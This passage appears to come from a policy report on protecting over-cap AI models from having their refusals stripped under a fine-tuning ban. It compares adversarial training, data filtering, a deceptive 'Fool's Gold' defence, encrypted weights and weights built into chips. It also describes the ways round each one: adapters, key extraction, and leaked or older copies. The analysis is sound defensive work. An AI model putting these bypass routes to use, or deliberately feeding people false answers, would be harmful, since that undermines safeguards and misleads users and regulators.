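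The defence would mislead some innocent people, because users often download modified versions of popular models without knowing exactly what was changed. A poison-control centre that chose one because it answered questions about overdoses could get a wrong dose, stated confidently. Russinovich would require developers to disclose the defence, but some copies may not include the original model's warning.

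The method also resembles the training on subtly wrong answers that produced emergent misalignment. The false answers in *Fool's Gold* likewise spread to procedural requests outside chemistry and biology. This spread is a benefit when the requests are harmful, but it also shows that the behaviour is hard to confine. The stripped version of gpt-oss-20b lost 9.8 points of accuracy on ordinary laboratory questions.

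The deception could also mislead a regulator. An institute that removes a model's refusals to test its knowledge might wrongly conclude that it has none. The developer would have to give evaluators a version without the deception, and that version would then be the most valuable one to steal.

### Hardware that restricts the weights

Hardware can restrict what people do with a model without changing how it behaves. A developer could encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved chips, or have them permanently built into a chip. Companies sell or have built early forms of both, though not to enforce a ban on fine-tuning.

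#### Encrypted weights

To restrict a model to approved chips, the developer distributes the weights only as an encrypted file. Each approved chip has a secret key installed at the factory, which it uses to prove its identity and show what software is running. A server then sends the chip a second key, which it uses to decrypt the weights in protected memory. If the server releases this second key only to software that runs the model, not software that trains it, a stolen file is useless to anyone without an approved machine.

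Most of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 and later chips have a "confidential computing" mode that encrypts data on its way to the chip and prevents the machine's owner from reading it there. Google announced in 2025 that it would use this kind of protection to offer Gemini on customers' own premises. The remaining parts are only proposals: chips that would run a powerful model only with a licence, and a treaty that would require all over-cap models to run on those chips.

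Existing protection is not reliable against an attacker with physical access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Nvidia's confidential computing mode depends on such processors. A treaty would have to assume much better-equipped attackers, since the holder of the machine might be a government.

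Encryption also protects only the encrypted copy. If an employee of the developer leaks the unencrypted original, it will run on any chip with enough memory. The approved software would have to reject adapters and steering as well as ordinary training, or the owner could change the model's behaviour without seeing its weights.

#### Chips with the weights built in

Chip designers can also put a model's weights into the wiring, where no software can alter them. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, announced such a chip in February 2026, with Llama 3.1 8B built in. The company aims to make the model faster and cheaper to run.

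The Taalas chip has fixed weights, but it also supports LoRA adapters, so its owner could train an adapter elsewhere and use it to change what the model does. A chip meant to protect refusals would have to leave out this feature and block other changes to the model's activations. No such chip appears to exist for a leading model.

Size is another obstacle. At 8 billion weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, although later designs may hold more. The owner would also have to replace the chips to fix any flaw in the model's safety training. The weights would be less likely to leak, but they still could, because the developer and the factory would have them as ordinary files.

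### Adding protection to models that already exist

Filtering the pre-training data, the method with the best results, can't be used on over-cap models because they have finished pre-training by the time a ban begins. A developer would have to train the model again from scratch, and a run of the original size would break the compute cap. Filtering is still worth requiring for new models below the cap because it takes so few resources.

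| Method | Can a developer add it to an existing model? | Does it change the weights? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against simulated attacks | Yes | Yes | The attacker doesn't try many times or train for long |
| Filtering pre-training data | No | Needs a new model | The attacker can't supply the missing material |
| False answers after refusals are removed | Yes | Yes | No clean copy is available |
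| Encrypted weights | Yes | No | No unencrypted copy leaks |
| Weights built into a chip | Yes | Not unless the design compresses them | The chip accepts no adapters |

TAR and Fool's Gold can both be added to a model after it has been trained, but each is a form of fine-tuning, so a total ban would forbid them. The compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty would probably allow Fool's Gold. Russinovich reports about 30 hours of training for a model with 31 billion weights. Even 100 H100s running at full speed would perform only about 10²² FLOP in that time, a tenth of MIRI's ceiling for post-training. TAR is harder to judge because each of its 750 steps includes at least one simulated attack of 64 steps. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly because it needed so much compute and was so delicate.

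The authority could approve the training and register the new version under the exemption for safety updates discussed earlier, but it should be reluctant to on present evidence. TAR made a model much less useful and weakened some of its refusals, and Fool's Gold would put deliberate falsehoods into a model that people may use for decades. The authority would need to repeat the strongest attacks many times itself, since a developer that tested a defence once could easily get a lucky result.

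Encryption avoids the legal problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. Building the weights into a chip usually requires compressing them, so the result would need the quick check suggested earlier for any compressed model. An agreement could therefore require encrypted storage and approved chips from the first day without making an exception to the ban.

Older versions of a model remain a danger even after the final one is hardened, because a thief who takes a base model or a version without refusals avoids every safeguard put into the final one. An authority that approved a more resistant version would have to make the developer destroy the earlier ones or keep them under stricter controls. Publishing a hardened version of an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 would achieve little, because anyone who wanted to remove its refusals would use the copy they already have.
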